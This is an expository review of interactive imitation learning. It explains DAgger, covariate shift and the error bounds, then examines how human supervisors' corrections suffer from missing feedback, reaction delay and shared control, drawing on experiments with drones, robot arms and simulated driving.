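# The Human Costs of Interactive Imitation Learning: Workload, Quality of Corrections and Danger During Training

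## How interactive imitation learning uses human corrections

Imitation learning trains a machine by example. A person performs a task, a computer records what the person did in each situation, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that roughly reproduces those actions. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. For example, a practised pilot can steer a small drone around a tree, but would struggle to write a formula that scores how good the steering is.

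Interactive imitation learning adds a second stage, in which the partly trained machine performs the task itself, a person corrects it during or after the attempt, and the corrections become training data for the next version. *DeMaVLA* (2026), for example, describes a clothes-folding robot whose operators step in when a fold goes wrong and retrain it on their corrections.

### A drone among trees

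Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, trained a cheap quadrotor with one camera to fly through woodland at up to 1.5 metres per second. The set-up is simple enough to use for defining terms.

The state is the drone's situation, including its position, its sideways drift and the locations of the tree trunks. The drone cannot observe all of this directly. Its observation is mainly a camera image, which software reduces to a list of numbers describing edges, texture and apparent motion. The action is a velocity to the left or right, since forward speed and altitude are fixed. The policy is the rule that turns the observation into an action. Here it is a simple weighted sum, ŷ = wᵀx, where x is the list of numbers and w is the set of weights learned in training. A demonstration is a flight by a human pilot,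 stored as a long series of images, each paired with the pilot's joystick command. The learner is the policy being trained. The supervisor is the person who demonstrates and corrects, called the expert in theoretical papers.

Behavioural cloning only fits the policy to those pairs. For the drone, this meant ridge regression, which finds the weights that bring the outputs closest to the pilot's commands while penalising large weights. Behavioural cloning is the same kind of statistical problem as building a spam filter.

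The drone's output affects what its camera records next, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one email has no effect on which email arrives next. Because pilots avoid trees fairly early, their flights are mostly straight stretches with trees passing at the side. The cloned policy is a little worse than the pilot, so at some point the drone heads straight for a trunk, closer than the pilot ever came. It now needs to turn hard, but the training data contain no hard turns at that range for the regression to fit. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts is called covariate shift.

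More demonstrations of the same kind do not teach a cloned policy to recover from its mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had a person steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. The cloned policy got no better as the number of human laps grew. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a cloned policy kept getting Mario stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them.

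### How fast the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Say the task lasts T steps and each step costs something between 0 and 1. Say also that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, measured on the states the expert visits. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of the learner's policy and J(π*) for the expert's. Then

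J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance of roughly ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may lead to a situation the demonstrations never covered, where in the worst case the learner makes a mistake on every remaining step, of which there can be nearly T. Multiplying the T chances for a first mistake by ε and by the T steps that may follow gives εT².

The bound assumes very little about the task, and in particular does not assume that the expert or the learner can recover from a mistake. This makes it pessimistic, but this kind of argument cannot give a tighter bound in general, because Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a decision problem with only three states attains it.

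### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in response. Applied to the drone, it runs as follows.

1. The pilot flies, and the computer fits a first policy to the recording, exactly as in cloning.
2. The drone flies under that policy.
3. The pilot gives the right action for every state the drone gets into. In the forest, the pilot moved a joystick whose commands the computer stored and did not send to the aircraft.
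4. The computer adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. It fits a new policy to the whole collection, and the drone takes off again under the new policy.

After a set number of rounds, the experimenters keep the policy that did best in validation. Step 3 closes the gap. If the drone heads for a trunk, that image enters the data labeled "hard right", and the next policy can learn from it. Step 4 matters because the proof relies on each new policy being the one that would have done best across all the flights so far.

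The drone that Ross and colleagues trained still failed after the first and second rounds when flying indoors among fake trees in 11 fixed arrangements. After the third round, it cleared every arrangement without the pilot stepping in. The video game kart stopped falling off its track after 15 rounds. Each round was one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. At five steering commands a second, a person would spend about 50 minutes labelling images for that one track.

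The guarantee behind DAgger rests on a second inequality:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

This bound has the same form as the first, with u in place of one T, but ε is now the learner's error rate on the states the learner itself visits. u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a drone drifts towards a trunk with room left to swerve, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the expert cannot undo the damage, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

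Some invented numbers show the difference. The forest drone received about ten commands a second, so a one-minute flight has T = 600. With ε = 0.001, the cloning bound is 360 units of extra cost out of a possible 600, enough to ruin the flight. With u = 5, the linear bound is 3. Both are upper limits, not forecasts, and an error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on the learner's states than on the pilot's because the learner's include all the odd ones.

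The inequality by itself does not produce a policy with a low error rate on its own states. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds one, given several conditions:

- The retraining method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight.
- Some policy of the chosen type must be able to match the expert on all the states collected. A weighted sum may simply be too crude for that.
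- The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and this figure supposes unlimited flights in each round. With only a few flights per round, their basic analysis asks for a number of rounds that grows with u²T².

Nobody runs hundreds of thousands of rounds, and three were enough for the drone. The theorem explains why the loop should help, but it does not guarantee performance with finite data, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. Newer theory from Foster and colleagues, and from Li and Zhang (2024) in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, also revises the comparison with cloning.

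### Sharing control by coin toss

The full algorithm also uses a probability, β. At each time step in round i, the system carries out the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise. The expert supplies a label either way.

At β = 1 the expert is always in control and DAgger reduces to behavioural cloning, while at β = 0 the learner always acts and the machine never executes the expert's choices. β usually starts at 1, because there is no learned policy yet, and is then lowered. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds shrink to zero.

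Lowering β gradually has some appeal because the first policies are poor and waste time in places a better policy will never visit. In the Mario experiments, halving β each round took Mario an average distance of 3,030 per stage, against 2,980 when β dropped to zero after the first round. Ross and colleagues attribute this small difference to early rounds in which Mario got stuck in one place and generated the same example repeatedly, until the expert's occasional action freed him. Multiplying β by 0.9 each round slowed learning because it kept the expert in control too often.

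Those experiments used a program as the expert, so losing control at random several times a second was not a problem for the expert. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this switching bothers a human driver because the car then seems to respond late or not at all.

### Who chooses the states

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) named the two ways of gathering data. In human-centric collection, which behavioural cloning uses, the supervisor operates the robot, so the data cover the states a competent person gets into. In robot-centric collection, the learner operates the robot and the supervisor labels the resulting states, so the data cover the states the learner gets into. DAgger collects data purely this way when β = 0.

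Their own task was to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster on a table. Human-centric trajectories stayed close to the useful paths, while robot-centric ones wandered over much of the table, into positions from which the arm had to back up or change direction sharply. Robot-centric collection is meant to capture such positions, because demonstrations lack them. But the supervisor would not have got into them and may have no practice in getting out.

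### The expert in the proofs

In the published pseudocode, the human appears in one line, which collects the pairs (s, π*(s)) for the visited states s. The function π* returns the right action for any state. Li and Zhang model the expert as an oracle in this sense.

The classical account assumes that the learner can query the expert about any state, however strange, that answering takes no effort, and that the answer is correct. The classical bounds count rounds and flights but not the pilot's hours. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which deals with agents that operate websites, likewise describes DAgger as assuming unrestricted access to the expert. Some analyses slightly relax the assumption that answers are correct. Laskey and colleagues allow the labels to contain random noise with a mean of zero, which averages out with enough data. But a pilot who turns too hard whenever the drone does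 not respond, as the forest pilot did, makes systematic errors that more data will not remove.

A program can meet the assumption, and many tests of these algorithms have used one as the expert. The expert for Mario was a near-optimal planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each button press. In *Deep Imitation Learning of Sequential Fabric Smoothing From an Algorithmic Supervisor* (2019), the supervisor is a routine that pulls the corners of a simulated cloth and has access to the cloth's exact position. The paper says that DAgger's need for constant labels therefore causes no problems in practice. In *IndustryNav* (2025), a simulated warehouse, the expert is the standard path-finding algorithm A*.

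Recent studies still use artificial experts, though often with a human trial alongside. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses an artificial expert for its main comparisons and a real person for one series on a racing track. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) used a frozen, already trained policy as the expert in simulation and a human operator on the physical robot. Their simulated learning experiments included only the four tasks in which the artificial expert reliably recovered from the learner's common failures. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it selects tasks by the expert's ability to respond, which would be one of the things to measure with a human expert.

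There is some evidence that substituting artificial data for human data affects the results. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on artificial and human demonstrations and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. The result does not carry over directly, because they studied a different family of imitation methods and used demonstrations rather than corrections. Still, corrections are often given in unfamiliar states, where people are probably no easier to simulate than in familiar ones.

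### Three ways to collect a correction, and three costs

In relabelling, DAgger's original method, the supervisor says what the right action would have been in a state the learner reached, but nobody carries out that action. In human-gated takeover, the supervisor watches the robot, takes control when they see trouble, and hands it back when the trouble is over. In robot-gated takeover, the system calls the supervisor when a measure such as the unfamiliarity of the state or the estimated risk of failure crosses a threshold.

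Both kinds of takeover mix the two styles of data collection, since the learner brings the robot to the state where the correction begins and the supervisor determines most of what follows. A few methods fit none of the three descriptions. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), the system continuously blends the person's commands with the policy's, without ever handing control from one to the other.

Relying on human corrections leads to worse labels, more work for supervisors and danger to people. Labels get worse because supervisors find it hard to tell, without taking the controls themselves, what correct behaviour looks like in states they would never have visited, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) explain in *ThriftyDAgger*. Supervisors also have to wait, as well as label and take over. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *TimelyDAgger* that under human gating the supervisor has to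 monitor the robot continuously, even if it rarely needs help. The danger comes from letting a policy move a real machine before it has finished learning.

Reducing danger during training can affect the human's workload and the corrections collected. When Ross and colleagues flew a drone through a forest, they let the pilot take control or force an emergency landing if a crash looked likely. This protected the drone, but it gave the pilot a second task besides labelling and kept some of the states nearest the trees out of the training data.

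## Why it is hard to label actions the robot does not carry out

The forest pilot's joystick had no effect on the drone while the learner was flying. Ross and colleagues noticed that the pilot got no feedback and reacted late. Research on driving and robot arms has also found that supervisors may not know how to get out of the situations a learner gets into, and that they tend to overcorrect when they share the controls with it.

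### Steering without feedback

Someone flying a drone can push the stick a little, watch how fast the trees slide sideways, and adjust the push a fraction of a second later. A pilot who is only labelling has to guess the whole command without this feedback, because nothing they do changes the drone's path.

Ross and colleagues found that their pilot could easily give the direction of a turn but had trouble judging its size, and often turned too far. One plausible reason is that the trunk keeps growing in the image however hard the pilot steers, which suggests to anyone used to flying that the command was too weak. Direction would have been enough in a game with only a left key and a right key, but the drone's policy outputs a sideways velocity, so it also learns from the size of the command.

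Laskey and colleagues add that this kind of labelling takes extra mental effort, since the supervisor has to imagine how the world would have responded. On rough ground that may be close to impossible. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a one-fifth-scale car to drive on dirt tracks at about 6 metres per second. They argue that a human driver on such a surface depends on instant feedback from the car, and that a single camera frame leaves out the motion the driver needs to know about. A bend looks much the same in a photograph whether the tyres are gripping or sliding, but the right steering is different. They used a planning program as the expert instead. It relied on positioning and motion sensors rather than images, and these cost over $6,000, while the learner's own sensors cost less than $500.

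Ross and colleagues kept their human pilot and gave the pilot a substitute for feedback. The screen showed the drone's camera image with two vertical lines over it, a white one for the learner's command and a red one for the pilot's. The red line moved left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the pilot's command would have taken the drone. Ross and colleagues report that the pilot's commands improved, but they give no measurement. Laskey and colleagues also drew the size of the command on the screen, but their participants still had trouble giving the same commands as when they drove the arm themselves.

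Engineers who work on remote driving use a similar aid, called a predictive display, to compensate for transmission delay. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which such a display reduced deviation from the path by 35% at a delay of 500 milliseconds and improved performance on a precision task by 20% at 700 milliseconds. In the paper's own simulator experiment, 29 people drove with a delay of 150 milliseconds, and the display made no difference. The delay had not significantly harmed their driving, which left little for the display to correct. A labelling pilot is worse off than any of these drivers, because their vehicles eventually responded to their commands and the pilot's does not. By analogy, then, the red line probably helps, but these studies did not test it directly.

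A line showing only the commanded direction is easy to display, but it leaves out the drone's momentum. In one of the forest flights, the drone swerved around a tree and was still rolling hard to the left when the next tree came up. The learner passed the second tree on the left as well, although the right looked more natural, because its motion sensor showed that it was still drifting left. The line would not have shown a pilot this drift.

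### Labels that arrive late

Pilots know what they are about to do when they are flying, but have to find out by watching when the learner is flying. If the drone suddenly turns towards a tree, the pilot has to notice, decide and move the stick, and meanwhile the computer keeps pairing new images with the old command. Ross and colleagues observed this delay, and add that a pilot who hurries to keep up may also give less accurate commands.

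Reaction delay also mislabels actions in video games. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, estimate that a player takes 250 to 300 milliseconds to see something and respond. In their example from Breakout, the player should move left at a certain frame but does so 287 milliseconds later. At 60 frames a second, the recording therefore pairs "left" with an image that appeared 17 frames too late. A labeller has a harder job than this player, who controlled the game, because the learner's next move may come as a surprise.

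When the pilot responds late, some of the drone's images get the wrong labels. The drone flew at up to 1.5 metres per second and received about ten commands a second. If the pilot took 0.4 seconds to respond, a figure invented for illustration, the drone at top speed would travel 0.6 metres before the stick moved. Four images that should be labelled "hard right" would be labelled "straight on" instead, and the first "hard right" label would go to an image taken 0.6 metres closer to the trunk. That is a fifth of the typical gap between trees in the denser of the two forests, which had about one tree for every 3 × 3 metres.

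To reduce the delay, Ross and colleagues let the pilot label after the flight, from a recording that played three times slower than real time. The pilot still takes 0.4 seconds, but only about 0.13 seconds of flight go by on the screen, or 0.2 metres. In general, if the drone flies at speed v, the pilot's reaction time is r and the replay is k times slower than the flight, the label is out of place by

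d = vr/k.

If a drone flies twice as fast, its replay needs to run at half the playback speed. Ross and colleagues also advise using slower replays for faster flights.

The formula treats reaction time as fixed, but it varies with the situation. In the game Frostbite, one player recorded by Zhang and colleagues took 217 milliseconds to decide in a simple situation and 1,158 milliseconds in a complicated one that needed several eye movements. A pilot who needed the longer time to understand a complicated arrangement of trees would place the label 1.7 metres too late in real time and almost 0.6 metres too late in the slowed replay. Moving every label earlier by the same number of frames would therefore correct only part of the error.

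Zhang and colleagues removed the mismatch by pausing the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. Their players averaged about 440 points in 15-minute sessions of Breakout, while earlier studies that ran the game at full speed reported no more than 79. The players were different people, so the pauses may not explain the whole gap, but extra time to think seems to lead to much better choices.

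Slow replay has several costs:

- It takes time. The drone flew 1.2 kilometres to collect the training data in the dense forest, which is about 13 minutes at full speed. Replaying all of it at a third of the speed would take 40 minutes. The true figure is lower because the pilot's own first flights need no relabelling.
- It rules out mixing in the expert's control, as Laskey and colleagues point out. DAgger's coin toss can only carry out the expert's action if the expert gives one during the flight. With offline labels, β has to be zero in every round after the first, and the expert can't free a learner that is stuck.
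- It doesn't free the pilot during the flight, because someone still has to be ready to prevent a crash. The same stretch of forest then takes up human time twice.
- It may distort the pilot's sense of motion. A drone that is sliding sideways towards a trunk appears to slide at a third of the speed, and the right command depends on the true speed.

### Situations with no obvious answer

Better feedback and more time are of limited use to a supervisor who doesn't know the correct action. When people did Laskey and colleagues' task themselves, they pushed forwards and sideways, which did little to prepare them to back the arm out of a bad position.

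There can also be more than one right answer, as when a tree trunk is directly ahead and the drone can pass it on either side. A pilot who is flying commits to a side with the first movement of the stick, because the drone starts to move that way and the other side soon stops being an option. A pilot who is only labelling doesn't control the drone, so they may choose right while the learner drifts left, until left becomes the better choice and they have to switch. Each label may be reasonable for its own image, but together they don't describe a manoeuvre that anyone would fly.

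Sometimes the pilot can't see the problem in a recording, and playing it slowly doesn't add detail. The drone's first camera produced images of 320 by 240 pixels, in which the pilot could not tell branches and bushes from the background. Such obstacles caused 31.7% of the failures in the first test area, a park with few trees. The pilot also made mistakes when flying. In the dense forest, with a better camera, the pilot flew about 500 metres per failure if only tree trunks count, and about 80 metres if branches and leaves count too.

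Conversely, the supervisor can know something that the learner doesn't. A further 29.3% of the failures in the park came from the camera's narrow field of view. Typically, the drone avoided one tree, turned to avoid another, and hit the first one sideways after it had left the camera's view. A pilot who remembers the first tree will give the right label, but nothing in the current image shows why it is right. Kelly and colleagues include this difference in their notation, where the human has the full state and the learner has only an observation.

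One way to avoid asking operators for unfamiliar recoveries is to return the robot to a point before things went wrong. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, did this with a two-armed robot that has 20 joints in each hand. Their system stores the last five seconds of the robot's state. When the operator expects a failure, they pick a moment from that window, the robot returns to the pose it had then, and the operator corrects it from there. The labels should be better, but the data contain fewer of the deep errors that a learner may still run into. The method also works only if objects can be returned to their earlier positions. The robot could not do this with a marker that had slipped between its fingers, so Zhu and colleagues did not use human corrections for the task of rotating a marker in the hand.

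### Sharing the controls with the learner

DAgger can give the supervisor some feedback by carrying out a random share β of their commands. But according to Kelly and colleagues, this makes the steering seem to lag, and drivers respond by changing how they drive. The altered commands then go into the training data as correct actions.

Their own comparison runs of DAgger, in which a car had to weave between parked vehicles, started at β = 0.85 and multiplied β by 0.85 after each of five rounds. The table shows how this schedule affects the driver. The last column is only illustrative because it assumes ten steps a second, as on the drone.

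| Round | β | Learner's share of control | Average unbroken stretch of expert control | Context switches per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 15% | 6.7 steps | about 150 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 28% | 3.6 steps | about 240 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 39% | 2.6 steps | about 280 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 48% | 2.1 steps | about 300 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 56% | 1.8 steps | about 300 |

A stretch of expert control ends at each step with probability 1 − β, so it lasts 1/(1 − β) steps on average. In the first round this is about two thirds of a second, long enough to steer and see some effect. By the fifth round it is 0.18 seconds, shorter than human reaction time, so control has usually returned to the robot before the driver can respond to the effect of their last command.

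The same numbers give a likely reason why people would overcorrect. Suppose the learner commands the robot to go straight while the supervisor wants it to move sideways at 1 metre per second, and the robot responds too slowly to follow each command, so it moves at the average of the commands it receives. In round five, a supervisor's command of 1 produces a sideways speed of only 0.44. A supervisor who pushes until the robot moves as intended will command 1/0.44, or about 2.3, and the computer records 2.3 as the correct action. In round one, it would have recorded about 1.2. Real supervisors won't be this consistent, but their errors would tend in the same direction.

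Kelly and colleagues base their argument partly on aircraft research, citing the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997). That report describes stabilising systems that share the control surfaces with the pilot and so reduce the pilot's authority over them. A pilot who doesn't know that such a system has reached its limit may ask for more movement than the surface can deliver. Kelly and colleagues describe the problem slightly differently, saying that pilots often know their authority is reduced and respond more strongly because of it. A DAgger supervisor is between these two cases, knowing that control is shared but not who has it at a given instant.

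When an aircraft's response doesn't match the pilot's command, the pilot's corrections can cause violent oscillations. In an early version of the T-38 training jet, the pitch stabiliser began to oscillate, and the pilot switched it off and took over by hand. Within a cycle or so the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and later 8 g, close to its structural limit. It recovered when the pilot stopped trying to control it. The council's committee blames most severe events of this kind on the design of the aircraft rather than on the pilot, and its examples of triggers include manual takeovers and changes of control mode. But no aircraft in these cases switched control at random several times a second, and nobody was using the pilots' commands as training data. The aviation record therefore shows that skilled people overcorrect when a machine responds unexpectedly, but it can't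 be used to estimate how much worse DAgger's labels get.

The direct evidence is weaker. Kelly and colleagues saw DAgger's driving become less stable in later rounds and suggest that perceived lag had made the labels worse, but this is a hypothesis. The learner's actions also determined more of the states by then, which could have had the same effect. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also write that frequent switching is a burden and can make the system unstable, but they cite Kelly and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

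Research on remote control suggests that the size of the lag matters. In Musicant and colleagues' study, drivers coped with a steady lag of 150 milliseconds. Older experiments summarised in *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* found that people essentially could not adapt their movements to a delay of 300 milliseconds. They also found that operators cope with delays by making a move and then waiting to see the result. A DAgger supervisor can't wait, because the learner keeps driving.

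Keeping β high for longer would give the supervisor more authority, but the data would cover fewer of the learner's own states. Kelly and colleagues see no clear way to pick a good value in advance, and testing values on a real car is expensive and risky. Setting β to zero stops the switching but also removes all the feedback.

### Giving the supervisor real control

Kelly and colleagues use human-gated takeover to avoid this problem. *DeMaVLA* adopts it for a similar reason, so that the operator doesn't have to keep labelling under mixed control. The robot then carries out the actions it learns from, although some of the labelling difficulty returns in the first second or two of a takeover.

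*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person who takes over while the robot is pressing on something can't instantly reproduce the force it was using. The arm jerks, and the computer may record the jerk as part of the correction. Joysticks and similar devices also take a moment to get used to. In the paper's own system, the policy keeps running while the person pushes the arm by a handle, so they can feel both the motion the policy is commanding and the size of their correction. The drawbacks are that the system needs a force sensor, the person must keep a hand on a moving robot, and the interface deliberately makes large corrections difficult.

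Robot hands have a similar problem with posture. If the operator's gloved fingers are open while the robot's are closed around a marker, an abrupt takeover makes the robot let go. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) avoids this by copying only the changes in the operator's fingertip positions since the takeover began. Zhu and colleagues preferred absolute positions, so that a command means the same thing in corrections as in demonstrations. Their screen shows the operator's pose next to the robot's so that the operator can match the two before taking over. After the takeover, the system blends from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds.

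During the blend, the computer stores the operator's live command as the label, not the mixture that the hand carries out. This keeps the artificial transition out of the training data. But at 30 recordings a second, up to 60 frames per takeover have labels that the robot only partly followed. The gap between these labels and what the robot did depends on how carefully the operator lined up their fingers beforehand.

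## Experiments on the quality of human corrections

There are good reasons to expect people to label a learner's states badly, but few experiments have measured how badly. Two studies had the same people train a learner both by demonstrating (cloning) and by relabelling (DAgger), with conflicting results. Students in Berkeley trained a better robot by demonstrating, while drivers in a simulator did slightly better by relabelling.

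### The Berkeley experiment

Laskey and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2016. It used the arm that pushes one object clear of a cluster. The arm could only turn at its base and extend or retract. Four fibreboard blocks, each about 10 centimetres across, lay together under a camera, and an attempt succeeded if the centre of one block ended up at least 10 centimetres from the centres of all the others. The policy was a deep neural network that turned the camera image into a rotation of up to 1.5 degrees and an extension or retraction of up to 1 centimetre.

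The participants were ten students who knew something about robotics but not about the algorithms under test. Each watched a trained robot do the task, practised both ways of teaching five times, and then drove the arm through 20 demonstrations with an Xbox controller. These 20 demonstrations were the starting point for two datasets. For the first, the student drove another 40 demonstrations. For the second, the robot made 40 attempts of its own, in two rounds of 20 with retraining in between, and the student labelled them afterwards. The order of the two methods varied between students so that practice and tiredness would not favour either one. A session took about two hours.

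To label an attempt, the student watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved.

Laskey and colleagues then tested each policy on 30 block arrangements that were not in its training data. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on relabelled attempts about 40%. Both kinds learned from 60 trajectories and shared the first 20, so the difference in success must come from the other 40.

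It could come from them in two ways, both of which Laskey and colleagues had predicted. The learner's own attempts contain awkward positions, where the right behaviour may be harder to learn even from perfect labels. Or the students may have given bad labels. The success rates fit either explanation, so the paper includes a further test of each.

### Relabelling one's own driving

To test the second explanation, five of the students drove five more demonstrations each, then watched the recordings and tried to reproduce their commands with the labelling tool. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation, the movement in and out. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relation between the two sets accounts for 36% of the variation in rotation commands and only 5% in translation commands.

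The students' labels were poor even though this task was easier than real relabelling. In a recording of a student's own demonstration, the arm follows the student's commands, so its next movement shows the command the student is trying to reproduce. In a real relabelling session, the arm is doing something wrong, so its movement doesn't show the correct command.

The follow-up can't show that people label worse in strange situations, because the students had driven into all the situations they labelled. It isolates the labelling method, which differed from driving in more than the lack of feedback. The students drove with a game controller at normal speed and labelled with a mouse at half speed, so some of the mismatch may just be the difference between pushing a small stick and dragging a pointer. Since nobody repeats a movement exactly, it would have helped to know how well students could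 reproduce their commands with the controller, but the follow-up didn't test this.

Correlation is also an odd measure for this purpose. A student who always asked for twice the right movement would score a perfect 1, so the low figures aren't evidence of overcorrecting. Correct commands given slightly late would score badly, although shifting the labels in time would fix them. If the original commands hardly varied, as they might when the arm mostly pushes forward, even small errors would lower the correlation. This could partly explain why translation scored so much lower than rotation.

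### Were the relabelled data harder to learn?

To test the other explanation, Laskey and colleagues set aside 10 of the 60 trajectories in each dataset and measured how far the network's commands on them were from the student's. The average translation error was 3.4 ± 1.0 millimetres with relabelling and 2.1 ± 0.2 millimetres with demonstrations only. The average rotation error was 0.014 ± 0.003 radians with relabelling and 0.009 ± 0.001 radians with demonstrations only. The errors are large in both cases, given that a single command could move the arm by at most 10 millimetres or turn it by at most 0.026 radians.

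The paper describes these differences as statistically significant, but the numbers after the ± signs are standard errors, and they don't support that. For two independent averages, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(1.0² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02 millimetres.

The difference of 1.3 millimetres is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and the difference in rotation is about 1.6. Both are below the usual threshold for significance, which is about 2 and slightly higher with so few people. The averages weren't really independent, since the same ten students produced both. A student-by-student comparison might have given a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't include one.

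If the standard errors were calculated across the ten students, the errors on relabelled data had a standard deviation of about 3.2 millimetres (1.0 × √10), compared with 0.6 for demonstrations. The average error on relabelled data was 3.4 millimetres, so a spread that large suggests that a few students had very high errors and the rest did not do much worse than with demonstrations. If so, relabelling may suit some people far less than others.

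Even a clear difference in test error would have been hard to interpret. Each network was tested on trajectories from its own dataset, so test error measured how predictable the labels were. Labels can be unpredictable because the student was inconsistent or because the right behaviour is complicated. The paper also has simulations and a theorem about the second possibility, and these concern the learner more than the labeller.

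The 20-point gap in success is the most useful result here, but it comes from ten people, one robot and one labelling tool, and its cause is still uncertain. Later papers have sometimes explained it less carefully. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), for example, attributes the difficulty to people's need for timely feedback when they control movement. That is plausible and fits the follow-up, but the follow-up changed the input device and the playback speed as well as removing the feedback.

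### Learning a person's labelling habits

In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) tried to repair human labels instead of avoiding them. They assumed that each person has habitual errors, such as turning the steering wheel too far, not far enough, too late or too early. If these habits persist from one drive to the next, a model can learn them and correct the labels accordingly.

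This requires labels for which the correct answer is known. Schrum and colleagues prepared 16 simulated drives in which a car heads for a large orange ball among obstacles, sometimes successfully and sometimes not. For each point along a drive, a path planner found the best route from there to the ball, and a controller calculated the steering angle needed to follow it, which is the correct label, o. The participant watched the drive and turned a steering wheel as they thought the car should turn, which gave the label a. As in the forest, the car didn't respond to the wheel. The first four drives were practice.

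The model predicts the difference

d = o − a

and adds its prediction to the person's label. It makes the prediction from the labels the person gave shortly before and after the moment in question, and from a short list of numbers, w, that describes the person.

Suppose that a driver always turns 1.5 times too far and 0.3 seconds late (the numbers are invented). The car should start a 60-degree left turn at second 2, but the driver keeps the wheel straight until second 2.3 and then turns it to 90 degrees. At second 2.1 the label is therefore 0. The model also receives the later labels, which show a large left turn, and w, which describes a driver who turns late and too far, so it changes the label to 60 degrees left. At second 2.5 it reduces the label from 90 degrees to 60. The model needs w as well as the labels because a different driver might produce the same 90 degrees by habitually turning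 too little, and the label would then have to be increased.

Schrum and colleagues trained the model on 76 people, learning the network and each person's w together. One part of the network estimates w from the labels and the predicted correction, and training rewards accurate estimates. Without this part, the model could ignore w and learn one average correction for everybody. For a new person, the computer keeps the network fixed and adjusts only w, starting from the average of the 76, until the model's corrections fit that person's calibration drives.

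The model gets no camera image or information about the car's position, so it can't determine where the car should go. It can only correct for consistent patterns in how someone turns the wheel. If a driver chooses the wrong side of an obstacle, the model will probably return a neater version of the same wrong choice. Any improvement it makes is therefore a sign that people's labelling errors are partly systematic.

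The labels came 55% closer to the correct ones for the 76 people in the training group and 37.6% closer for a new group of 42. An earlier pilot, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021), reported 63% with 34 people, on a drive that the model had not trained on. The model had trained on those 34 people, though, so the 37.6% is a better guide to what a newcomer can expect. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from the calibration drives, which the computer also uses to set the newcomer's w.

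To check whether w described real habits, Schrum and colleagues compared each person's labels directly with the correct ones. They aligned the two using dynamic time warping, a method that stretches and compresses two series in time until they match as well as possible. The remaining difference in height indicates whether someone turned too far or not far enough, and the amount of shifting indicates whether they were early or late. w correlated with both tendencies, at −0.47 and 0.49 across all 118 people, though less strongly than in the pilot (−0.69 and 0.70). Video game experience was weakly related to w (0.19), and in the pilot, w had no clear relation to personality or trust in automation.

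### Teaching with repaired and unrepaired labels

The 42 new people then taught three cars to reach the ball in a drive not used for calibration. One car learned by cloning, one by plain DAgger, and one by DAgger with repaired labels. All three started from the same single demonstration, and the order varied. The policies received the camera image and the car's position and motion, but not the locations of the ball or the obstacles.

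Cars trained with repaired labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as DAgger cars and 2.6 times as often as cloned cars. After the seventh round, all 42 cars trained with repaired labels had reached it at least once, while some of the cars trained by the other two methods never did.

The comparison with DAgger is the most informative about label quality. In both conditions the same people watched a learner drive and turned the wheel, and the only designed difference was that in one of them a computer changed the labels before training. Much of DAgger's poor performance here therefore came from errors that a model could remove without any view of the road. People who tended to respond late gained more from the label changes (a correlation of 0.36), which fits this explanation, although that tendency accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the gain.

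Part of the gain may be unrelated to individual habits. The model learned from the output of a planner and a controller that steer smoothly, and smoothing anyone's labels might help. A fourth car, trained with the same average correction for everyone, would have shown how much the personal numbers contribute.

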